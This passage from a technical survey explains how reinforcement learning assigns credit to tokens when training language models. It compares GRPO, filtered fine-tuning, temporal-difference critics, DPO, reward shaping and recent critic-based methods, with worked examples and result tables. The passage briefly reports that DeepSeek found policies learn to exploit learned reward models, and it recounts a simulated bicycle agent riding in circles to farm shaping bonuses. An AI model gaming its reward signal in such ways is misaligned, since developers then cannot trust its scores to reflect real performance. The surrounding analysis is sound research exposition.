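| LR | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| LL | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |

The success, LR, makes L more likely as the first word, and the failure, LL, makes it less likely by the same amount, so these two updates cancel. Both samples make R more likely after L, since LR raises the probability of R directly and LL lowers the probability of L. The probability of R after L rises from 50% to 62%, while L and R remain equally likely as the first word. The samples RL and RR teach the model to write L after R in the same way.

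The updates to the first word cancel only because the second word was a coin flip. For the earlier model that writes R second 80% of the time, starting with L gets an average signal of +0.3 and starting with R gets −0.3. The first word's credit depends on what the model tends to write next. As the model learns which second word to write after each first word, the difference between the two signals disappears.

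This process does not give L or R a fixed value. The same signal affects the two positions differently because the model's probabilities for the second word depend on the first.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

GRPO became popular after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to learn from. At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and a program checked the final answers or tested the code. R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between markers. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

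The researchers decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including ones that score individual steps, because they had found that the policy learns to exploit them. One reason they gave for not using a critic is that it has to predict the final score from an unfinished response, and a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. If the model later corrects an early mistake, that mistake is a poor predictor of the final answer. This difficulty is a practical reason to treat the whole response as one action, but it doesn't imply that partial responses have no expected score.

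The final R1 model went through further training stages, which used worked examples and learned reward models for general requests. The helpfulness reward depended only on the summary at the end of a response, while the harmlessness reward also depended on the reasoning.

Later work has changed many details of GRPO. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two variants. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO weights the loss by token and loosens the clipping. Both still rely mainly on the final outcome. To save compute, Choi and colleagues sample two responses per prompt instead of many. They predict the baseline for each response from the model's internal activity while it writes the other, but each response still gets a single advantage.

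Other researchers have moved away from giving every token in a response the same credit. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) covers methods that assign advantages to segments of a response or imitate temporal-difference learning without a critic. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) cautions that over long training runs, the instability of finer-grained credit may outweigh its benefits.

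### Reinforcement learning or filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, take the bandit reading furthest. They trace it to two structural assumptions in the way DeepSeek and others model the problem:

- The state is just the sequence of tokens so far, so it contains every earlier action.
- The reward arrives only at the end, and the algorithm spreads it evenly over the tokens.

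They argue that under these assumptions, GRPO reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to make given example texts more likely. In the filtered, iterative version, the model writes the examples itself, a checker sorts them into right and wrong, and the process repeats with the updated model.

The derivation starts from the GRPO formula, drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and assumes that the ratios stay inside the clipping band. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the advantage can move outside the sum over tokens. With right-or-wrong scoring, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage and all wrong ones share one negative advantage. The resulting update makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight for each group.

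The experiments compared GRPO with versions of filtered fine-tuning that use fixed weights. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Model and task | GRPO | Correct and wrong responses | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
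| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | – | – |

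Fine-tuning on both kinds of response comes close to GRPO except on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where GRPO leads by 5.5 points. Samineni and colleagues call the performance comparable, but they give a single score for each method, so it is hard to know whether that gap is noise.

The title is stronger than the derivation supports. With scores of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE already works by making the model's own correct responses more likely, and bandit problems are a normal part of reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simplifies GRPO to the same form and finds that it differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in that the examples come from the model being trained.

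That difference can matter a lot. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on small sets of counting problems. In one method, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per problem once from the untrained model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. GRPO beat this method by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on three sets of prompts, even though Chaudhry had searched for the best settings only for fine-tuning. Three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. Chaudhry notes that these results do not contradict the earlier one, because Samineni's version drew fresh responses from the current model at every step. It also learned from wrong responses, unlike Chaudhry's.

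Whether a response is called one action or a sequence of actions makes little difference to the question about preferences, because either way the checker scores the complete text and not the individual steps.

### Why responses get longer

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model learning to spend more time thinking, checking its work and trying alternatives. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to uniform credit combined with the division by length in the GRPO formula. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token response but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token response. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones.

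Their measurements on Countdown fit this account. Under GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers first became shorter, then much longer, while its correct answers lengthened only slightly. When they trained the model on correct responses alone, response length hardly changed.

The length bias comes from dividing by response length, not from giving every token the same credit. Without the division, every token in a wrong response gets −1 regardless of length, and the average REINFORCE update favours longer text only if longer text scores better. Dr. GRPO removes the division for this reason. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* also omits it, so if DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with that formula, this bias can't explain why the model's responses grew longer.

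Responses can also lengthen without the division. Chaudhry used DAPO's version of the loss, which gives every token equal weight, but the share of test responses that hit the length limit still rose from 4.3% before training to 8.7% after GRPO on problems of mixed difficulty. In a control run with random rewards, it was 4.7%. Both runs spread credit in the same way, so the difference suggests that rewarding correct answers caused the growth, though there was only one control run.

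Some of the added length is probably useful. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit late in training, both accuracy and response length jumped. But *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that rescaling rewards to discourage length often improved performance while shortening responses, so longer reasoning is not always better. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the choice of algorithm also contributes to length. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, commonly subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from the reference model, which may hold length down. GRPO applies the drift penalty separately from the reward.

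### Package valuing within a response

The objective J(θ) contains only the score of a complete text. A developer can therefore train on any scoring rule for complete texts, however strongly the parts interact. Suppose a model writes a program with two functions, and the program passes its tests only if both use miles or both use kilometres. Neither unit is better on its own, but because the tests score the combination, the model can learn to make the second function match the first, just as it learned to make the second word differ.

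The same applies to Schick's job applicant if all three of her decisions belong to one response. A grader that gives higher scores to final positions with more money will score accepting every swap below refusing every swap. Training then favours refusing the series without anyone having to value each swap separately, which is package valuing in Schick's sense.

Outcome training allows a model to value a response as a package but does not guarantee that it will. If a grader gives one point for each correct item in a list, the scoring rule is additive, and training on it gives the model no reason to value the list in any other way. The grader's rule determines how the parts interact, and the bandit formulation only ensures that the algorithm itself doesn't require the score to be a sum over the parts.

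The model also has to find a good combination before training can reinforce it. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model still solved none of the Countdown test problems after training with either GRPO or filtered fine-tuning. If every response in a group fails, they all get the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from.

### Values across separate episodes

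The argument does not extend beyond a single episode. Cai emphasises that this kind of training draws prompts independently from a fixed collection, so a response does not affect which prompt comes next. The objective averages the scores of separate episodes, but the model never has to choose between combinations of them. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt also removes any constant shift in that prompt's scores, so if a grader added 10 points to every response to one prompt, the advantages would not change.

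Suppose the dean makes his three offers in three separate conversations, and the grader scores each conversation by whether that swap was worth $20. The model will learn to accept each time, and no score will reflect the $60 loss. A model that would refuse the whole series if it saw the three offers together would earn the same scores, because it never sees them together. So we can't conclude from this training that the model values the series at the sum of its parts.

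The developer decides where one episode ends and the next begins. When an agent takes dozens of actions, a single score at the end applies to the whole run as a unit, including the agent's responses to text it didn't write. If the developer instead scores each action as a separate episode, using only its immediate result, the unit is one action, and the training signal no longer reflects how the actions work together.

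## The view that the two methods differ only in how they estimate credit

Where a developer ends an episode affects what the model learns, but how many actions the developer counts within it may not. On a third view, calling a 500-token answer one action or 500 is a choice of notation. The model, the grader and the average score that training tries to raise are the same either way, so the best policy is too. Observed returns and bootstrapped values are then two ways of estimating how much each token adds to that average. They differ in noise and error, but both push the model towards the same goal.

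### One problem in two notations

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) formalise the many-action description as a token-level decision process, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Because the state holds the whole text, a single reward on the last token can reproduce any grader's score, as it did in the two-word task.

Training on human preferences already combines the two descriptions. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the usual reward model scores complete responses, as in a bandit problem, while the algorithm that trains on those scores learns a value for every token.

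For the plain policy gradient, the two descriptions give the same update. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, derives this while correcting his own earlier remark that treating tokens as separate actions makes the gradient noisier. Write S(t) for the gradient of the log-probability of token t. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the two estimates are:

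One action: R · [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(T)]
Many actions: G(1)·S(1) + G(2)·S(2) + … + G(T)·S(T)

G(t) is the total reward from token t onward. If the only reward comes at the end, every G(t) equals R, so the two lines are identical for every sampled response, not just on average. The result also holds for an agent that reads web pages or program output, because the probability of that text does not depend on the model's parameters and so drops out of the gradient.

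The two lines differ if tokens earn rewards of their own. The one-action estimate multiplies every S(t) by the total reward, including rewards the model had already earned before token t. The many-action estimate leaves those earlier rewards out. Suppose the first word earns 1 if it is L, the second earns 1 if it is R, and the model picks both by coin flip. It has just written L. Its next word changes the log-odds of R after L by the reward times 0.5 if the word is R, or times −0.5 if it is L:

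| Second word | Using the total reward | Using the reward from the second word onward |
|---|---|---|
| R | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| L | −0.50 | 0 |
| Average | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The averages agree because the reward for the first word is the same whichever word comes next, so it acts as a badly chosen baseline. But the variance is nine times as large in the middle column. Jang concludes that with per-token rewards, treating tokens as separate actions should reduce the noise. He says companies score whole responses because good token rewards are hard to specify and because properties such as passing a test belong to the complete answer.

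His original remark was about variance growing with the square of the response length. That can happen, because a sum of T terms has T(T−1)/2 pairs that may vary together, but the growth depends on the length of the response, not on how many actions the developer counts.

PPO commonly uses a per-token drift penalty. Because this penalty counts as a token reward, the two estimates agree on average but not on every sample.

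### Hidden token rewards

The same argument works in reverse. Suppose each token has a true reward that nobody can measure, and the response's score is the sum of these rewards. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on the score alone gives, on average, the same gradient as training on the hidden rewards. At each token, the score includes the hidden rewards of earlier tokens, but the current choice cannot affect those, so they add nothing to the gradient on average.

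They use this to defend methods such as GRPO against the common complaint that giving intermediate tokens a reward of zero looks wrong, since a reader can often grasp the point of a response well before the last word. The theorem means that the algorithm does not need to assume anything about where in the response the value lies.

The theorem assumes that the hidden rewards add up to the score, but it does not require additive preferences. Each hidden reward may depend on the entire text before its token, so any score can be divided up this way. For the same reason, dividing up the score can't recover information that the score lacks. If a grader checks only the final answer, a correct answer reached through bad reasoning scores 1, and its hidden rewards must also add up to 1.

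The theorem also does not cover noise. To reduce it, He, Xia and colleagues propose stopping at selected points in a response, sampling several completions from each, and averaging their scores. The change in the average from one point to the next estimates the credit for the text in between. This gives step-level credit from outcome scores without a critic or bootstrapping. They predict that it will outperform GRPO if the developer can draw enough samples, but they base this on the mathematics, not on experiments.

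### How TD errors add up to the score

Temporal-difference learning can look like a different objective because it rewards progress at every token. But when the only reward comes at the end, the intermediate estimates cancel, as they did in the earlier three-token example:

δ(1) + δ(2) + … + δ(T) = R − V(start)

The two-word model that chooses each word by coin flip has an expected score of 0.5 before it writes anything, so V(start) = 0.5. After L the expected score is still 0.5, so V(L) = 0.5. The finished answer LR scores 1, so V(LR) = 1. The TD errors for LR are therefore 0 for the first word and 0.5 for the second, and they add up to 0.5, which is 1 − V(start). For LL, the TD errors are 0 and −0.5.

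| Answer | First word, lambda 0 | Second word, lambda 0 | First word, lambda 1 | Second word, lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| LL | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second word's advantages are the same under both settings. For the first word, the lambda 1 advantages cancel across the two answers, as they did under the policy gradient, while the lambda 0 advantages are both 0. Training on both answers at once would therefore produce the same update with either setting. Training on LR alone with lambda 1 would make the model more likely to start with L, and a later sample would have to undo that change. Bootstrapping avoids that noise here but doesn't change what the model learns on average.

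The cancellation works for any estimates, including wrong ones, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that each token gets the right share. If the critic estimated V(L) as 0.8, the TD errors for LR would be 0.3 and 0.2, which still add up to 0.5. But with lambda at 0, L would get credit of 0.3 every time, even though starting with L is no better than starting with R.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar cancellation to learn values from outcomes. V* is the expected return from a state under the best policy, and Q* is the expected return from taking a given action in that state and then following that policy. If the state and action fully determine the next state, as in text generation, Q* equals the step's reward plus V* of the next state. The score of an episode is therefore the sum of Q*(state, action) − V*(next state) over its steps.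 Any candidate value function implies a score for each episode, so a learner can test candidates against the observed scores without seeing the rewards for individual steps.

Training without a critic may also involve something like a value function. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) study the signal that passes backwards through a language model during a GRPO update. Because attention links each position to earlier ones, this signal carries information about later tokens back to the internal states behind earlier tokens. In a simplified model where choices vary smoothly, they prove that the signal is on average the gradient of the value function, meaning the direction in which changing the current state would raise the expected return. Language models choose discrete tokens, so for them the result is only approximate, with a smaller error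 where the model is nearly certain of its next token. This suggests that GRPO retains some information about value without a critic, but the result does not make GRPO equivalent to temporal-difference learning.

### Direct preference optimisation and per-token values

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a useful test of the view because its inventors derived it from the one-action description. It trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred, and uses neither a critic nor a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the policy that best balances a high score against a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model. For that policy, the score of a response y to a prompt x is:

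R(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

When DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels. The ratio of probabilities then acts as an implied score, and training adjusts the model until the preferred responses tend to score higher.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the same training rule from the token-level process. For each token a written in state s, the best policy satisfies:

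β · log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

Here V is a value function that includes the drift penalty. The right-hand side has the form of a TD error. Summing it over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total score minus V(start). When DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, V(start) cancels too. The one-action and many-action derivations therefore lead to the same formula.

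In the two-word task, suppose the reference model chooses each word by coin flip and β is 1. The best policy under the drift penalty then starts with L half the time and follows L with R 73% of the time. The left-hand side of the equation is 0 for the first L, 0.38 for R after L, and −0.62 for L after L. The totals for LR and LL differ by 1, as the grader's scores do. Although the model was fitted to comparisons of whole answers, we can read a credit for each word from its probabilities. The credits for L and R swap after a first R, so a word's credit depends on the word before it.

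A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues show that the logits are a Q-function for some reward, meaning that they give the value of each token in its context. This is true of any language model, including one trained only to predict text, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the implied reward matches what people want. DPO brings that reward closer to people's preferences by fitting it to their comparisons.

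To see whether the implied credits make sense, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job negotiation and changed it to give the wrong salary and too senior a position. The model's implied rewards dropped at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, even though the training data had never marked individual words as right or wrong. But the researchers tested this by inspecting examples, and they describe the result as an early qualitative sign.

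They also had the trained model search for high-probability responses by keeping five candidate texts at a time. This raised its win rate against reference summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. The per-token reading predicts an improvement because high probability should indicate high value, but searching for likely text might also help for other reasons. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

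### Adding step rewards without changing the best policy

Developers sometimes want to reward progress directly instead of waiting for the final score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

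F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The same policies are then optimal under the old and new rewards. If γ is 1 and Φ is zero in every final state, the rewards added over an episode sum to −Φ(start), whatever the system does. All responses to a prompt start in the same state, so their total rewards shift by the same amount and their ranking does not change.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate what can go wrong otherwise. A simulated bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching its goal. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward followed by a step back now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by arriving. This happened in a more complicated simulation from 1998, where the agent rode in circles around its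 starting point. Subtracting 3 points for each step back fixes the problem, because a round trip no longer earns a bonus. The corrupt dean profits in the same way, from a series of swaps that ends where it began but pays him each time.

A language model can't return to an earlier state, because each token makes the text longer. So for bonuses to be safe, they only have to add up to the same total for every complete response to a prompt. In the two-word task, a bonus of 0.3 for starting with L doesn't change the ranking if the second word after an L always gets a penalty of 0.3. Without that penalty, LR scores 1.3 and RL scores 1, although the grader gives them equal scores.

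According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adding this form of bonus and rescaling all rewards by a positive constant are the only reward changes that are safe in every environment. Any other change could make a worse policy look best in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function. It makes learning easy because every state then has a value of zero under the new rewards, and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. If a critic supplies the potential, the new reward for each step is r + V(next state) − V(current state), which is the TD error. Rewarding the model for the critic's estimate of its progress preserves the best policy, even if the critic is inaccurate, as long as training also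 counts all later rewards. With lambda at 0, training doesn't count them, so errors in the critic can matter.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based shaping rewards is equivalent to starting with different value estimates. On that account, the rewards give the learner a head start without changing its task.

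Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a developer can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards without changing which policy is best, but that using Q-values can lead to a worse one. For example, suppose the score of LR drops to 0.9 while RL stays at 1. The model that writes L or R with equal probability as its first word, and R as its second word 80% of the time, then has an expected score of 0.46 at the start, 0.72 after L and 0.2 after R.

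| Answer | Grader's score | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 0.9 | 0.72 + 0.9 = 1.62 | 0.26 + 0.18 = 0.44 |
| RL | 1 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | −0.26 + 0.8 = 0.54 |

Summing Q-values counts the expected reward after the first word as well as the final reward, so it favours the first word that works best with how the model currently tends to continue. Advantages subtract the previous expected reward at each step, which preserves the 0.1 difference between the two answers.

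### How much data a single score costs

The same policy can be best under two kinds of feedback, but finding it can take very different amounts of data. Jia and colleagues compare learning from a fixed set of past episodes when the learner sees the reward for every step and when it sees only each episode's total. They assume that the total is a sum of hidden step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action, and that the learner's set of candidate reward functions includes the true one. A learner that sees only totals finds the step rewards that best fit them, adds those rewards to the data, and runs any standard algorithm on the result.

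They prove that learning from fitted step rewards requires more data than learning from real ones by at most a polynomial factor in H, the number of steps. Errors in the fitted rewards could in principle cancel out over the recorded episodes but not under a new policy. They show that this problem is limited for states that occur often enough in the data.

The guarantee depends on coverage, which compares how often the target policy reaches a state and takes a given action there with how often that happens in the data. Suppose an episode consists of setting 20 switches up or down, the target policy always sets them correctly, and the data come from coin flips. If the state is just the number of the current switch, each correct setting appears in half the episodes, and the ratio is 2. If the state also includes all the earlier settings, the final state and setting of the correct sequence appear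 together in about one in a million episodes, and the ratio is 1,048,576.

For language models, the state is the whole text so far, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge in discussing DPO that this makes covering states as hard as covering complete responses. Any score then satisfies the assumption about hidden rewards, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be of much use. The same problem affects learning from step rewards, so it does not favour either kind of feedback.

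Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it sees only a total score. They also assume that the score is, on average, the sum of H hidden step rewards, each between 0 and 1. If coverage is good, a learner that sees only the score needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy. The known minimum with step rewards is on the order of H³/ε². The extra factor of H comes from compressing H rewards into one number, since their hardest example has deterministic transitions and only two actions per step.

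Learning can take far more episodes when the score is not a sum. Ren and Xie consider outcomes that count as a success only if every step succeeds, such as opening a lock that needs all 20 switches to be right. They prove that the number of episodes any learner needs grows like 2 to the power H, where H is the number of steps, even when the coverage ratio is at most 2. For 20 steps, by their bound, a learner needs more than 260,000 episodes to get within 0.125 of the best policy, while one that could see whether each switch was right would need only one episode.

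Redefining the state as the full sequence of settings makes this score a sum again, with a single reward at the last switch, but it also raises the coverage ratio to about a million, so the difficulty remains. Ren and Xie also show that learning stays practical under some rules other than sums, roughly those where one can still infer enough about the individual steps from the outcome.

In most current training, the model generates its own episodes, which can help because it can collect informative ones. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that needs an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the number of steps and a measure of how varied the reachable states are. They again assume that the total reward is a sum of hidden step rewards. They also construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcome feedback takes exponentially more episodes than learning from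 step rewards as the number of reward features grows. The two results are compatible because the measure of variety can be very large.

The theory therefore supports the claim that outcome scores and step rewards can share a goal, but not that they are equally informative. A correct step label gives the learner information that final scores may provide only after many more attempts. A critic trained on outcomes has no such extra information, but it can make better use of the scores the grader has already given.

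### Conditions for the equivalence

The two methods are exactly equivalent when the value estimates are correct, the state contains everything relevant and the goal is to maximize the expected score. Temporal-difference learning then gives each token the same credit that Monte Carlo returns would give it on average. Because this credit depends on all the text before the token, it doesn't push the model towards additive preferences, and the values still reflect any interactions the grader rewards.

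The argument can fail if the critic is inaccurate, the state omits part of the history, or the developer cares about something other than the average score, such as avoiding rare disasters. It can also fail if training stops before the noise averages out, or if the algorithm reuses old responses and clips the updates token by token. Even when two methods have the same best policy, they may leave a model with different dispositions in situations that rarely came up in training.

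## How much bootstrapping current language-model training uses

Whether those conditions hold depends on how developers train their models. The dispute over what temporal-difference learning does to preferences bears on today's language models mainly if their training bootstraps. Much current training does not, because GRPO and its relatives have no critic and so no estimates to bootstrap from. But critics came back into use in 2025 and 2026, and several recent methods bootstrap, including one that Z.AI used to train the open model GLM-5.2. Most of these methods bootstrap when they assign credit to tokens, but not when they train the critic.

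### From PPO to critic-free training and back

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first popular chatbots, used a critic from the start. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, traces this approach to InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. A reward model gave a single score to each response, typically around 500 tokens long, and PPO used a critic to turn that score into an advantage for each token.

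With reasoning models, whose responses to hard competition problems can exceed 30,000 tokens, DeepSeek and many others dropped the critic in favour of GRPO and similar methods. A critic is a second large model to store and train. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note that critic-free methods often perform better when the critic fits poorly, and that several influential comparisons tested critics only at lambda 1 and at much lower values. DeepSeek's comparison for R1, for example, used 1.0 and 0.95, which is extremely low for responses of that length.

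Developers had new reasons to want a critic when they began training agents. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, an episode averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so it is hard to tell from a single score which turn mattered. Comparing attempts in groups also means waiting for the slowest attempt in each group. A critic can assign credit to each token separately, using only one attempt.

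Two methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, adapted critics to long responses. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports that VC-PPO trains the critic before reinforcement learning begins and uses different lambdas for the critic and the policy. VAPO also adjusts the policy's lambda to the length of the response.

### Two places where bootstrapping can enter

Lambda affects both the target that the critic learns to predict and the advantage that updates the policy. Many implementations use one lambda for both because they compute the advantage and then add the critic's old estimate to get the target. VC-PPO sets lambda separately for each.

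If the critic's lambda is 1, it learns to predict the final score from every unfinished response. If it is below 1, the critic learns partly from its own later predictions. The policy's lambda determines whether those predictions also affect a token's credit. For the first token of an L-token response with a single score R at the end, the advantage can be written as:

A(1) = λ^(L−1)·R + (1−λ)·[V(2) + λ·V(3) + … + λ^(L−2)·V(L)] − V(1)

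V(t) is the critic's estimate before token t. The weights on the score and on the later estimates add up to 1, so λ^(L−1) is the share of the target that comes from the observed score. It is also the weight of the final TD error, which is the only TD error that contains the score.

Small changes in λ change this share a lot. VAPO's length-adaptive rule sets λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the response length and the developer chooses α. This keeps the share at about exp(−1/α) at any length.

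| Policy lambda | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.999888 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 1 − 1/(αL), α = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 − 1/(αL), α = 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Early RLHF may therefore have relied on bootstrapping more than most training does today. With lambda at 0.95, the score of a 500-token response has a weight of less than one in 100 billion in the first token's advantage, so nearly all the information about that score has to reach the first token through the critic.

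Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Li2SAO* that if the current policy generated the responses and the value estimates are exact, every lambda gives the correct direction of improvement on average. If the estimates are wrong, only a lambda of 1 guarantees this, because below 1, errors in later estimates distort the credit for earlier tokens.

In the two-word task with lambda at 0, a critic that overrated L by 0.3 gave it 0.3 too much credit. If a critic made the same error in every state after the first word of a long response, that word would get about 0.15 too much credit with α at 1.5, because about 49% of the target comes from the critic's later estimates. The developer's objective is still the highest average score, even though some credit is misassigned. A critic that keeps learning from observed scores can correct this error.

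### Critics that only supply a baseline

In their main experiments at Mistral AI, Venkatraman and colleagues set both lambdas to 1, so there is no bootstrapping and the critic serves only as a baseline.

Their main idea is to give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer, which makes it easier to predict whether an unfinished solution will succeed. This doesn't bias the policy's updates as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token being scored. The critic can therefore use a reference solution, or other responses to the same prompt and their scores, but not the rest of the response it is evaluating.

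The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on three kinds of task. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of short puzzles, the critic received the correct answer. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output or finds an input that would produce a given output, the critic received three other responses and their scores. On Sudoku, which the model solved one cell per turn, the critic received the completed grid.

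The critic with extra information led to the highest training rewards in all four experiments, two of which used Reasoning Gym. An ordinary critic did better than a group average on Reasoning Gym, slightly worse on CodeIO and clearly worse on Sudoku. It may have done poorly on Sudoku because judging an unfinished grid without the solution requires solving much of the puzzle.

They also tested a mixture of the ordinary critic's estimate and the group average, which gives the critic more weight as its predictions improve. The mixture beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, including formal mathematics, but did worse than the group average on Sudoku.

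All of these methods train on the same task score and change only the baseline. In a further test on Reasoning Gym, Venkatraman and colleagues lowered the policy's lambda from 1 to 0.999888, which leaves the score with 40% of the weight at 8,192 tokens. Rewards rose substantially with both kinds of critic. The test used only two runs per setting, but it suggests that moderate bootstrapping can help even when a lambda of 0.95 would not.

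### Why lambda 0.99 can destabilise training

To look for the causes of instability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound method should bring the training score close to 100%, so a failure would point to the method rather than the difficulty of the problems.

Ordinary PPO collapsed even with lambda at 1, so bootstrapping was not the only problem. Replacing PPO's clipped ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability made training stable, but lowering lambda to 0.99 made it unstable again.

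One reason was that the critic predicted values outside the range 0 to 1, even though every score was either 0 or 1. Restricting its estimates to that range removed the extreme values and let the training score approach 100%.

The critic's target caused a subtler problem. Researchers often judge a critic by the share of variation in its targets that it explains. With lambda at 0.99, this share quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so it could match them without predicting the final scores well. When Qi and colleagues trained the critic on final scores alone and left the policy's lambda at 0.99, training became steadier and faster.

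They next compared ways of setting lambda for the policy. With lambda at 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition peaked early and then fell. With lambda at 1, the policy avoided this fall but learned more slowly. The length-adaptive rule with α at 0.4 was the best compromise. Under that rule, only about 8% of the first token's target comes from the observed score, although the critic learns entirely from observed scores.

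In larger tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters, the complete method used one response per prompt and matched or beat Dr. GRPO, which used 16. Both used the same total number of responses, but the comparison did not count the compute used to train the critic. The method changes how training assigns credit but keeps the same objective.

### Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization and GLM-5.2

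*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link between bootstrapping and a large released model. Its method, SAO, is for systems that generate attempts while updating the model. GRPO must hold finished attempts until the rest of their group finishes, and by then the model may have changed. SAO takes one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes.

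SAO has no group to compare against, so it needs a good critic. The developers train the critic beforehand on a lot of data, then update it twice for every update to the policy. They freeze its attention layers because those layers had made its training unstable. The critic's lambda is 1, so it learns from full returns. The policy uses the length-adaptive rule with α = 1.5.

For a 10,000-token response, the policy's lambda is 1 − 1/15,000, or about 0.99993. The final TD error is weighted by about exp(−1/1.5) = 0.51 in the first token's advantage, so the observed score makes up about half of that token's target and the critic's estimates at later tokens make up the rest. The score's share rises to about 72% for a token halfway through and 100% for the last token.

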